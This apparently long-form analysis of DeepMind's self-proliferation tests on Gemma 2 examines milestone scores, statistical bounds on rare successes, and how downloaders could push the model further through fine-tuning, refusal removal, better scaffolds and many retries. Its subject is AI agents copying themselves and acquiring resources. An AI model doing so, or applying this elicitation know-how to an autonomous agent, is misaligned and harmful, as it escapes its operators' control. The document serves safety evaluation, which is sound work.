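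Google probably used the score for success on all milestones, which is also 1/10 for Gemma. This is an inference from the matching numbers, as Google does not define "early warning" or explain how it counted. The card's other nine lines of dangerous-capability results, on hacking and persuasion, all agree with the report, so Google seems to have drawn on the same set of results. The label "early warning" also fits, since a model can pass milestones separately before it can complete a challenge, and a developer would want early warning of that.

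Google might also have made a copying error, or used a separate measure that happened to give the same number. It seems unlikely that Gemma passed a whole challenge in a later test, because the October 2024 version of the Gemma Team's report still gave 0/10. Anyone quoting the result should therefore use 0/10 for complete challenges and, if they mention the 1/10, say that it probably refers to separate milestones.

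### The June and October versions

The Gemma Team published the first version of *Gemma 2* on 27 June 2024, when the 9B and 27B models came out. It has the same self-proliferation scores, caption and discussion as the October version, including the sentence about the Bitcoin wallet.

The Gemma Team did revise other parts of the report. It added a section on how much training data the models memorise, replaced a chart of user ratings with a table, and updated benchmark scores for the 2B model, which it had not yet released in June. That model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 17.7 to 20.1. The team did not add detail to the self-proliferation results or test the 2B model on the challenges. The unchanged scores suggest that the June figures were not provisional, but they are not evidence that anyone repeated the test.

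### What the report omits

The paper by Phuong and colleagues predates Gemma 2, so it can't contain details of Gemma's runs. Both versions of the *Gemma 2* report also omit the following information.

- **Results by challenge.** The Gemma Team gives only totals, apart from the remark about the wallet. Phuong and colleagues had published results for individual tasks with the first Gemini models, so a format for this already existed.
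- **The number of attempts.** If Gemma succeeds at a milestone one time in ten, it has a 10 percent chance of passing with one try, 65 percent with ten and 99.5 percent with fifty. The 22 successes mean something different in each case. The Gemini tests used ten tries per milestone, and DeepMind may have kept to this for Gemma, but the report does not confirm it.
- **Uncertainty.** The Gemma Team prints error ranges for several of its persuasion studies, such as £3.72 ± £1.07 for the average donation to charity after a conversation with Gemma. It prints none for self-proliferation.
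- **Transcripts.** A record of the wallet attempts would show whether Gemma chose the wrong software, misread an error message, ran out of context or refused.
- **The scaffold.** There is no description of the tools, the prompts or the way the scaffold handled Gemma's short context window. It is also unclear whether the Gemini models had the same setup.
- **The smaller models.** The report has no self-proliferation scores for the 2B and 9B models.

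The number of attempts and the error ranges are both missing, and each omission makes the other worse. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how precisely we know the underlying chance of success. It also separates performance on a fixed set of tasks from performance on the wider range of tasks they represent. Even a perfectly measured 22 out of 45 would describe only these 45 steps, and Gemma might have scored noticeably higher or lower with a different set of cloud services or programs.

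The lack of scores for the smaller models matters because those models are easier to copy. At two bytes per parameter, the 9B model takes up about 18 gigabytes and the 2B model about 5, compared with 54 for the 27B model, so an agent built on either smaller model could run on much cheaper machines. Both did worse than the 27B model on programming benchmarks and would probably have passed fewer milestones. The 27B scores are therefore a reasonable guide to the most that the family could do in this test, but they don't show how much of that ability the smaller models had.

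Neither document gives a score that would have changed the decision to release. In the model card, Google states that the results for large-scale harms were within acceptable thresholds under its internal policies, but doesn't give the threshold for self-proliferation. Google therefore accepted 22 milestones and no complete challenges, but readers can't tell whether it would also have accepted 30 milestones or one installed Bitcoin wallet.

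## What does zero out of ten rule out?

An agent that fails all ten challenges may still be able to pass such challenges sometimes. If we treat the ten challenges as independent trials with the same success rate, p, the chance of failing all ten is (1 − p)^10. If p is 50 percent, that chance is one in 1,024, so Gemma 2 27B's zero out of ten is strong evidence against a rate that high. If p is 10 percent, the chance is 35 percent, so the result is only weak evidence against that rate.

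Statisticians turn this into an upper limit by deciding how surprising a result has to be before they reject a rate. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is the rate at which ten failures would happen 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

At 97.5 percent confidence, the upper limit on the agent's success rate is 31 percent. These limits are loose. An agent with a 26 percent success rate would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in another ten tries. To bring the limit below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, testers would need 299 failures in a row, and to bring it below 0.1 percent, 2,995.

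### Ten unequal challenges

The calculation assumes that all the challenges are equally hard, but they aren't. The *Gemma 2* report calls the Bitcoin wallet challenge the easiest, and a model's success rate there could be far higher than its rate at setting up a language model on a rented server. If Gemma attempted each challenge once, the 26 percent limit still holds for the average of its ten success rates, but not for each one. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time at one challenge and never at the other nine would score zero out of ten in one test out of twenty.

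Gemma may also have attempted each challenge more than once. If it failed all ten of ten tries at each, there would be 100 failures, and the limit on a success rate shared by all ten challenges would fall from 26 percent to 3 percent. The limit for any single challenge would still be 26 percent. The report doesn't give the number of tries, so readers can't tell which limit applies.

The trials may not be independent either. Suppose the scaffold discarded so much of the record that Gemma often lacked information about its earlier steps. That fault could cause all ten failures, and ten failures with a single cause are little more informative than one failure, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 95 percent.

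Finally, DeepMind did not choose the ten challenges at random from everything a self-proliferating agent might have to do, so even a precise success rate on them would not necessarily apply to other cloud providers, other ways of earning money or other software. Results from such tests usually have several levels, with repeated attempts within each task and tasks within subject areas. UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, warns that conventional analyses don't account for uncertainty across these levels and can therefore overstate or understate what a model can do.

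### Tighter limits from milestones

Milestone results can put a much tighter limit on the success rate than complete runs can. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the two Gemini 1.0 models failed ten times at each milestone of "Implement paper", and Phuong and colleagues reported from these failures that a complete run would succeed less than once in 2,700 tries.

Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on the results. They began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely at each milestone. After ten failures, the average estimate for a milestone is one in 12, so the average estimate for the whole challenge is one in 12^4, or about one in 20,700. The reported limit is higher because it is set to have a 97.5 percent probability of lying above the true rate, given the starting belief and the results.

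Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse the same record with a method that needs no prior belief. If the success rate is the same at all four milestones, 40 failures imply that it is at most 8.8 percent, with 97.5 percent confidence. The corresponding limit for a complete run is 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600. This is smaller than the Bayesian limit, but the two have different meanings. The Bayesian limit is what someone with a particular starting belief should conclude about these models, while the confidence limit comes from a procedure that rarely errs, whatever the true rate is.

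The 40 failed steps give a limit thousands of times lower than the 31 percent that ten failed complete runs would have given. Most of this reduction comes from the assumption that an agent must pass all four milestones in sequence to complete the challenge. If there is a shortcut past the third milestone, failures at that milestone are no evidence about an agent that takes the shortcut.

All of this concerns Gemini. DeepMind has published no comparable record for Gemma, and we can't assume one because Gemma had 22 successes. If Gemma passed one milestone of "Implement paper" and failed ten tries at each of the other three, the limit for a complete run would rise from one in 16,600 to about one in 650. Even that limit is slightly too favourable, because it does not account for the analyst choosing the three milestones after seeing the results.

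The limit would be weakest for the challenge in which Gemma passed every milestone. Suppose that challenge had three milestones. If Gemma succeeded once in ten tries at each, the estimated chance of a complete run would be 0.1 percent. If it succeeded five times in ten at each, the estimate would be 12.5 percent. Both results would appear in DeepMind's table as three successful milestones and no complete success.

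### Many attempts at the same goal

An upper limit on the success rate of one run doesn't directly limit the risk from an agent that keeps trying. At a success rate of one in 2,700, an agent that started afresh each time would need about 27 runs for a 1 percent chance of success and 1,900 for an even chance. Google can't limit how many runs people make with a downloaded copy of Gemma.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a series of attempts a campaign, and show that the risk depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails. Suppose the challenge has k milestones, each with success rate p, and the agent makes B attempts in total. Each attempt is one try at one milestone, so a complete run without mistakes takes k attempts.

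Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. To finish, it needs k successes in a row. Such a streak can end at attempt k at the earliest and attempt B at the latest, so there are B − k + 1 possible places for it. The chance of a streak at any given place is at most p^k. Adding up the places gives at most (B − k + 1) × p^k, and when B is much larger than k this is close to:

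P(success) ≈ B × p^k

Now suppose that the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. It needs k successes anywhere among the B attempts, with any number of failures in between. There are B(B − 1)…(B − k + 1)/k! ways to choose which k attempts succeed, which is close to B^k/k! when B is large. Each choice has a probability of p^k, so:

P(success) ≈ (B × p)^k / k!

Both approximations require many attempts, a small p and a small result. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and, with four milestones, multiplies it by 16 in the second.

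For the Gemini record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its risk of completing "Implement paper" might exceed 1 percent. They used exact calculations because the approximations are poor for short campaigns. The answer is 185 attempts if every failure restarts the task, and 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The table shows the risk for an agent with an 8.8 percent success rate at every milestone, the highest uniform rate that the record allows.

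| Attempts | Risk if every failure restarts the task | Risk if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 185 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

More testing also helps much less if the agent keeps its progress. In the restart case, seeing 20 failures at each milestone instead of 10 raises the number of safe attempts from 169 to 2,427, according to a simpler formula. If the agent keeps its progress, the number rises only from 10 to 19.

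Self-proliferation probably falls between the two cases, and often closer to the second. An agent that fails to create a wallet still has the wallet software it installed, and a login key stays on the disk after a failed login. But an agent may lose everything if the cloud provider closes its account or its credit runs out. If an agent in the table could save its progress only once, after the second of the four milestones, its risk after 50 attempts could be as high as about 7 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if every failure restarted the task.

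### When the formulas fail

The limits on campaigns, like those on single runs, hold only if the agent has no other route to the goal. The transport assumption must also hold throughout the campaign, meaning that the agent's success rate at a milestone never rises above the rate in the tests. An agent that learns from an error message breaks this assumption, because it is more likely to succeed after a failure than before.

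A shared cause can break the condition even if the agent learns nothing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which one hidden factor decides whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds or fails. Suppose an agent starts with a good plan 8 percent of the time, and passes every milestone when it does and none when it doesn't. Testers who start it afresh at each milestone would measure a success rate of 8 percent, which 40 failures don't rule out. Multiplying four such rates gives a 0.004 percent chance of a complete run, but the true chance is 8 percent, about 2,000 times higher.

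People who run an agent many times will also use different instructions, and some instructions will work better than others. The chance of at least one success in n runs is then:

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with prompts meant to draw out dangerous chemical and biological information, among other behaviours. They measured how likely each prompt was to produce the unwanted output, even if it had not yet done so, and found that much of the risk often came from the few most effective prompts. They then used the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

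DeepMind's published totals for Gemma aren't enough to make such a forecast, which requires a success probability for each prompt. Those probabilities would also be harder to measure than the ones Jones and colleagues used. In most of their experiments, they could read the probability of a short, specified text directly from the model. An agent's success at setting up a server depends on dozens of commands and on the machine's replies, so testers would have to run the agent many times to estimate how often it succeeds.

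### A check on milestone estimates

Højmark and colleagues tested how well milestone estimates match real success rates. They chose ten tasks that agents could complete fairly often, so that they could measure the true rates through repeated runs. The tasks involved running Python code, using a command line and solving logic and mathematics problems, and they ran most of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also chose tasks whose steps depended on one another, which should favour the method. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 tries at each milestone.

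They graded the complete runs in two ways. The strict grading required correct answers at every milestone, in the right order, and a correct final answer. The milestone estimates worked well under this grading, and the measured rate fell outside the 97.5 percent interval for only one task. The other grading considered only the final answer, which is usually what matters in practice. Under that grading, the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, each time above it.

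These are the results for six of the tasks, with success judged by the final answer. The last column gives a probability derived from expert help, using a rule explained below.

| Task | Success in 100 complete runs | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of the estimate | Estimate from expert help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
| Calculate freon volumes | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% |
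| Scavenger hunt through folders | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% |
| Collatz sequence program | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Modify and rerun a script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Some of the seven misses are more serious than others. The Collatz result exceeds its limit by less than one percentage point, which sampling error could explain, since the success rate comes from 100 runs and has a standard error of about four points. The freon and scavenger hunt results are much too far above their limits for sampling error to explain.

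The script task is the most relevant to self-proliferation because success is rare. The agent succeeded in three of 100 runs, ten times the milestone method's upper limit of 0.3 percent. If the true rate had been 0.3 percent, only about 0.4 percent of such tests would have had three or more successes. Under strict grading the agent succeeded once. About a quarter of tests would have at least one success at that rate, so the method's only miss under strict grading may have been due to chance.

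Højmark and colleagues attribute the underestimates to successful runs that took another route. They expect the problem to be worse in realistic work, such as debugging a large program, which can be started in several sensible ways. Some self-proliferation tasks allow fewer routes. For example, it is hard to generate a wallet address without first having a wallet. Implementing a research paper probably allows many more, so the limit of one in 2,700 for the Gemini models could be too low. The experiment can't show by how much, because the gap varied widely from task to task.

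Other fields have better methods for estimating rare events, and Højmark and colleagues recommend adapting some of them. They note that the milestone method already resembles subset simulation, a technique from reliability engineering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, from statistical physics and particle simulation. It keeps the simulated cases that come closest to the rare event, makes new variations of them and repeats the process, so the data determine the intermediate stages. To use it on an agent, testers would still need a way to measure how close each unfinished run came to success.

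### Can expert bits be a probability?

The formula P(success) = 2^(−bits) gives absurd results even for a single challenge. Gemma needed about 1,246 bits per challenge on average, which would mean a one in 10^375 chance of success. Even a test of ten billion challenges couldn't justify an estimate that small.

The formula that estimates success from expert help ranks two of the tasks in the table in the wrong order. In the doubling task, an agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on for eight milestones. The agent succeeded in 96 percent of complete runs, but the formula gives 0.4 percent. This is what one would expect if the expert accepted the agent's first proposal eight times, at the minimum of one bit each, since 2^(−8) is about 0.4 percent. The formula gives a higher estimate, 0.8 percent, for the script task, at which the agent nearly always failed.

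Højmark and colleagues trace the error to importance sampling, a technique for studying rare events by making them happen more often and then correcting for the change. An expert who picks good proposals makes success more common, so the correction should depend on how often the agent would have made progress without her. If 14 of its 16 proposals would work, her choice barely helps, and the estimate for that step should be about 7/8. DeepMind's scoring rule gives at most 1/2. Over ten such steps, the chance of success should be about 26 percent, but the rule gives at most 0.1 percent. Over 100 steps, it gives at most one in 10^30, even for an agent that never makes a mistake.

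The experiment with expert help had only three runs per task. Leaving out the runs that failed even with help should have raised the estimates, but they were still too low for all ten tasks.

The conversion is even less meaningful for written solutions, which probably account for most of Gemma's bits, because the formula then gives the probability that the model would write one particular text. Consider an agent that always completes a task but words its 1,000-token solution differently each time, with an average of one bit of unpredictability per token. Its success rate is 100 percent, but the chance that it writes any particular one of its successful solutions is about 2^(−1,000). The probability of one solution is only a lower limit on the probability of success, because the agent may succeed with any of the others. A safety case needs an upper limit, which cannot be derived from the number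 of bits.

### The case for an early warning

The scores can still serve as an early warning, which doesn't require an exact probability. Even a biased test can show whether models are getting closer to self-proliferation if the bias is similar for every model, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the older Gemini 1.0 Ultra on both milestones and bits.

The milestone count can also rise well before complete runs start to succeed. Suppose a model is equally good at every milestone and completes an average challenge, with 4.5 milestones, in 1 percent of runs. It would succeed at each milestone about 36 percent of the time. With ten tries at each and one success enough for a pass, it would pass about 44 of the 45 milestones on average. Even with ten runs of each challenge, it would most likely complete only zero or one of them. Gemma passed 22 milestones, so by this measure it is well short of a 1 percent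 success rate on complete challenges. It could be much closer if one hard step, such as opening an account, were all that kept it from completing several challenges.

Gemma's failure at the wallet challenge adds some reassurance, because an agent that could replicate reliably in the real world should be able to pass it. Real self-proliferation also requires several abilities together. Even if Gemma succeeded 26 percent of the time at each of three necessary tasks, it would complete all three in a single pass less than 2 percent of the time. Zero out of ten is therefore good evidence that Gemma, as DeepMind ran it, could not self-proliferate reliably, but much weaker evidence about rare successes or long campaigns.

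DeepMind has since acted on a warning of this kind in cybersecurity. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was significantly better than earlier Gemini models at tasks that could help with cyberattacks. The model had not reached the relevant danger threshold in the Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind's policy for testing models for severe risks, but DeepMind decided to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

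## Could people who download the weights get further?

People who download the weights could probably get further. DeepMind tested the released, instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B, and the *Gemma 2* report describes no attempt to train it for the ten challenges. They can do that training themselves. They can also write a better scaffold, retry as often as they like, bring in a stronger model, or do the hard steps by hand. Researchers call this kind of effort elicitation, and a test with little of it can badly underestimate what a model can do.

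OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, argues that assessments of such releases should also test the changes a malicious user could feasibly make, including further training. DeepMind's published scores come from models without such changes, though some of them are still relevant to what the changes could achieve.

| Change | Gemma 2 score that bears on it |
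|---|---|
| Better prompts and tools | None directly |
| Training on agent tasks | None |
| More attempts | Challenges with every milestone passed (1/10) |
| Help from a stronger model | None for Gemma; Gemini 1.5 Pro's 25/45 milestones are a rough guide |
| Human help at hard steps | Milestones passed (22/45) and expert bits (12,462) |

### Prompts, tools and the context limit

METR (2024) measured how much agents built on GPT-4 gained from OpenAI's training and how much from better scaffolds. Its 195 tasks were moderately easy and included repairing faulty servers and keeping a program running while another program tried to shut it down. In a simple scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded 5 percent of the time before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, while the version released in June 2023 succeeded 30 percent of the time.

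METR then added tools to the scaffold for editing files, browsing the web and structured reasoning. It also had the agent propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best one. The success rate rose to 38 percent, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. But Gemma's users can work directly on its weights, which METR couldn't do with GPT-4.

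A bad scaffold can also lower a model's performance. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a much larger gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33 percent on a set of software repair problems with low elicitation and 62.2 percent with high elicitation. If DeepMind's scaffold suited Gemma poorly, a user might get much better results after an afternoon's work on the scaffold.

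The most obvious limit to work on is Gemma 2's context window of 8,192 tokens. If the instructions and the next reply take up 2,000 tokens and each earlier step takes up 800, only seven earlier steps fit. Setting up a language model on a rented server takes more steps than that, so details such as the server's address or which installation the agent had already tried could drop out of the window. A user could have the scaffold save such details in a file and shorten long outputs. METR found that one of the public scaffolds performed very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran for too long.

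No published source shows that the short context caused Gemma's failures, and comparison with the Gemini models suggests it wasn't the only obstacle. Gemini 1.5 Pro can take in more than a million tokens, yet it passed only three more milestones than Gemma and completed no challenge. Gemini 1.0 Ultra had about four times Gemma's context and passed six fewer milestones than Gemma. This is weak evidence, because the models differ in other ways and DeepMind may not have let the Gemini agents use their full context windows. Installing a Bitcoin wallet is also a short task, so a short context should matter less there.

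### Training on agent tasks

The Gemma Team fine-tuned Gemma 2 on example answers, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, with a reward model aimed mainly at conversation. The team doesn't mention training it to use a command line or recover from failed commands. Gemma may therefore have had more room to improve than the GPT-4 version that METR started from.

Recent experiments with Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, give an idea of how much such models might improve with more training. *CLI-Universe* (2026), *FACET* (2026), *Terminal-Universe* (2026) and *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) report scores before and after training on records of agents at work. The scores are from versions 2.0 and 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line.

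| Model | Training data | Score before | Score after | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,272 runs | 2.6% | 4.9% | 2.1 | *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,000 runs | 3.4% | 33.4% | 2.0 | *CLI-Universe* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,200 runs | 27.3% | 35.6% | 2.1 | *FACET* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,200 runs | 40.8% | 47.6% | 2.1 | *FACET* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 32,000 records | 41.6% | 52.8% | 2.0 | *Terminal-Universe* |

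Qwen3-32B's improvement of 30 percentage points was not an isolated result. *Terminal-Universe* lists seven trained versions of the same model, from different groups, with scores between 24.3 and 33.4 percent. More training data did not reliably help. The version trained on 490,000 examples scored 27.4 percent, while one trained on 3,200 scored 31.8. The version trained on 3,200 examples comes from *Meta-Task* (2026), which used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

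Gemma 2 27B is close to Qwen3-32B in size, and it also seems to have had little training for this kind of work. But Qwen3-32B is newer and has a longer context, and many of the recorded runs probably wouldn't fit in Gemma's. The result for Qwen3-8B shows that a model with a very low score doesn't always have a large hidden ability that a little training would bring out. Terminal-Bench results are also weak evidence about opening accounts or earning money. I expect training would help Gemma most with installing software and fixing errors.

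The teacher also matters. *CLI-Universe* used runs by Kimi-K2.6, a much stronger open model from 2026 that wasn't available when Gemma 2 came out. People who download the same weights today have ways to improve them that didn't exist in 2024.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive bounds on repeated attempts that hold only if success rates never rise above the tested ones. Training is meant to raise those rates, so bounds from the released model also don't apply to a retrained one.

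### OpenAI's worst-case test

To find the limits of its open model gpt-oss-120b before release, OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They did not test self-proliferation.

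They first trained the model to stop refusing. It then complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. If Gemma refused any part of DeepMind's challenges, a determined user could probably remove those refusals too.

For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and led by one point on that one.

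The cybersecurity results are more relevant to Gemma because the agent had to work through a command line over many steps. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking exercises. Its score on a separate set of professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error. They also trained it to imitate successful runs by a stronger model, and tried a scaffold that chose among several proposed actions. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. On five simulated networks, where an agent has to link several steps into a complete attack, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints.

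Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The agent wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more training on hacking helped little. They left self-improvement out of the worst-case training for a similar reason. The model was far from the danger threshold, and they thought a little more training was unlikely to improve the necessary agent skills much. That reasoning is hard to apply to Gemma 2, whose developers describe no agent training.

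The study also did not establish a firm upper limit on what gpt-oss can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days, a deadline an attacker would not have.

### More attempts

Wallace and colleagues also estimated what an attacker could gain from persistence alone. They fitted this formula to the share of professional hacking exercises that the model solved at least once in k tries:

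pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of one try, and α accounts for the tendency of tries to fail for the same reason. Tries are independent when α is 1, but when α is 0.5, 100 tries count as only 10 independent ones. By their estimate, the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75 percent of the exercises.

An attacker could make that many tries on a private machine, but probably not against a live system without being noticed. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction between settings where an attacker can start over and settings where one failure ends the attempt. Self-proliferation involves both, since an agent can retry an installation repeatedly but may lose a cloud account after one mistake. The paper also found that an agent gained more from revising its prompt between tries than from repeating the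 same attempt, so counting repeated tries alone underestimates what a persistent user could achieve.

DeepMind's scores suggest that Gemma would probably have completed one of the ten challenges with more tries. It passed every milestone in that challenge, so a scaffold that saved its progress and repeated the failed steps should eventually have got it to the end. Gemma failed at least one milestone in each of the other nine. More tries would help there only if it had at least a small chance of passing the failed steps, and the published totals don't show whether it did.

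### Help from a stronger model or a person

A user could let Gemma do the routine work and send the difficult steps to a stronger model. If a scaffold always chose the better model for each milestone, Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro together would pass at least 25 of the 45 milestones, and might pass all of them if their successes overlapped very little. This setup would depend on Google's servers, so Google could cut off access. A stronger open model would avoid that problem, but the user would then have little need for Gemma.

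The milestone score is the most relevant to human help, because starting the model from a prepared state is like having a person complete the earlier steps. If somebody did the 23 steps that Gemma failed, it could in principle do the other 22. A person could also open and pay for one cloud account and let many copies use it. This would not count as self-proliferation as the Gemma Team defines it, because the agents would not be acquiring resources for themselves, but it could do much of the same damage.

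Written instructions might get Gemma further. At very roughly 300 words per challenge, instructions equivalent to Gemma's bit total would fit easily into its context window. Someone could write them once and give them to every copy. But they would go out of date as websites and software changed, and the bit count doesn't show that Gemma could follow them.

### Was Gemma too far from success for this to matter?

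Gemma couldn't install a Bitcoin wallet, the easiest of the ten challenges. A defender of the release could reasonably say that it was far from being able to self-proliferate and that no easy improvement would have changed this.

The milestone score gives this reply some support. Gemma failed about half the steps even when it didn't have to complete the earlier ones first, so better memory and more patience alone would probably have left most challenges unfinished. Larger improvements are harder to dismiss. An agent that succeeds at each step half the time completes an average challenge, with 4.5 milestones, in about 4 percent of runs. That would rise to about 9 percent if a better scaffold added 8 percentage points at each step, and to about 37 percent if training added 30. An agent that started from zero at every step would complete the challenge only 0.4 percent of the time after the same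 30-point gain. The 8- and 30-point gains match what METR and *CLI-Universe* measured on whole tasks, so applying them to milestones is only an illustration.

The wallet result doesn't show how far Gemma was from success. Gemma may have lacked the skill to install software at all, or it may have chosen the wrong program, a mistake that one sentence in the prompt could have fixed. The number of expert bits for that challenge would help distinguish these cases, but DeepMind published only the total for all ten challenges.

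That sum is a poor predictor of what training could do, and a high total before training isn't evidence that training would fail. Expert bits mostly measure how improbable a written solution is to the model, and training on a text makes that text more probable. A user who trained Gemma on the solutions could bring the total close to zero without making the model any better at unfamiliar tasks.

The Gemma Team's comparisons only partly support DeepMind's other defence, that stronger open models were already available. Llama 3 70B beat Gemma 2 27B on four of five standard benchmarks, but Gemma scored higher on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, by 1218 to 1206. In the October version of the report, four models marked as open rank above Gemma on Chatbot Arena: two versions of Llama 3.1, one called Athene and a version of DeepSeek-V2. But the DeepSeek version is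 dated 28 June 2024, the day after Gemma 2 27B came out, and the other three came out in July. None of these comparisons measures how well a model works as an agent.

OpenAI made a more direct comparison by running several rival open models through its biology tests. Wallace and colleagues admit that this probably underestimated the rivals, because OpenAI did not give them the same extra training. They also warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of open releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a major step.

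## Why do the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports give no self-proliferation scores?

Repeating the Gemma 2 tests on each new generation would show whether the family was moving closer to self-proliferation, but DeepMind's reports on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 contain no such scores. For Gemma 3, the Gemma Team explained that a thorough test of a more capable model is often enough to clear a less capable one. It gave no reason for Gemma 4. The most likely explanation is that DeepMind had by then dropped autonomy from the list of dangers it tests for.

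### The record by generation

| Generation | Self-proliferation | Other dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma (early 2024) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gemma 2 (June 2024) | Scores for the 27B model | Scores for hacking, finding software vulnerabilities and persuasion; a verdict in words on weapons knowledge |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Nothing | A verdict in words on weapons knowledge |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Nothing | Nothing |

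"Weapons knowledge" here means knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which AI developers usually shorten to CBRN.

The first report, *Gemma* (2024), covers models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The Gemma Team ran public safety benchmarks for problems such as toxic language and social bias, and had its own testers look for misuse. It admitted that it couldn't stop people from fine-tuning the models for malicious purposes, and that nobody had an established framework for evaluating the harms of open models. It said it might test later models more extensively as capabilities advanced. DeepMind had already run dangerous-capability tests on larger models for *Gemini*, where Ultra solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that took longer exploration and planning. The Gemma Team did not cite those results in its case for release.

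*Gemma 2* gives a hacking score for one first-generation model, CodeGemma 1 7B, a programming version of the first Gemma. It solved 12 of 76 fairly easy challenges. DeepMind published this score as a comparison for a later model, so a missing score doesn't prove that nobody ran the test.

### Not reported or not tested?

Judging by the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), DeepMind very probably didn't run the ten challenges on Gemma 3, though the Gemma Team doesn't say so outright. The team writes that it had evaluated earlier Gemma models for capabilities relevant to extreme risks. For Gemma 3, it "prioritised a streamlined set of evaluations" and kept in-depth tests for models that might present a heightened risk.

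The Gemma 3 report singled out only CBRN knowledge, because the models had become better at science and technology. The team gave them multiple-choice questions and concluded that their CBRN knowledge was low, but the report gives no score.

The same reasoning would have justified a new self-proliferation test. Gemma 3 27B scored 29.7 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, against 20.4 for Gemma 2 27B. Its context window holds 128,000 tokens, up from Gemma 2's 8,192. The team had also used the results of running code as a training signal. These changes should all help an agent install software on a rented server. DeepMind already had the challenges and the prepared starting states, so repeating the milestone tests would probably have taken little work, though measuring expert help would have taken more.

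The missing scores are harder to interpret for Gemma 4. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that the new models undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". Taken literally, that includes Gemini's dangerous-capability tests, which would mean that DeepMind has results it chose not to publish.

The rest of the report suggests a narrower meaning. The team reports findings only on content safety, with major improvements over Gemma 3 and few unjustified refusals. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, repeats the claim about Gemini and lists what the evaluations are meant to prevent: child abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The team also reuses a remark about balancing development speed with targeted safety testing, which accompanied the decision to skip in-depth tests in the 2025 Gemma 3 report. DeepMind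 may have tested Gemma 4 for self-proliferation, but the only sign of it in either document is the general claim about Gemini.

Content-safety tests can't replace self-proliferation tests because they measure how often a model's answers break DeepMind's policies. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score regardless of what it could do. DeepMind ran the Gemma 4 tests without safety filters, which makes them more relevant to a downloaded copy, but the models still had the refusal behavior they learned in training, which users can remove.

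### Testing a stronger model instead

The Gemma 3 heuristic can be written as a short argument. Let S be the stronger model's ability at a dangerous task, W the weaker model's ability, and T the level at which the ability becomes dangerous:

If W ≤ S and S < T, then W < T.

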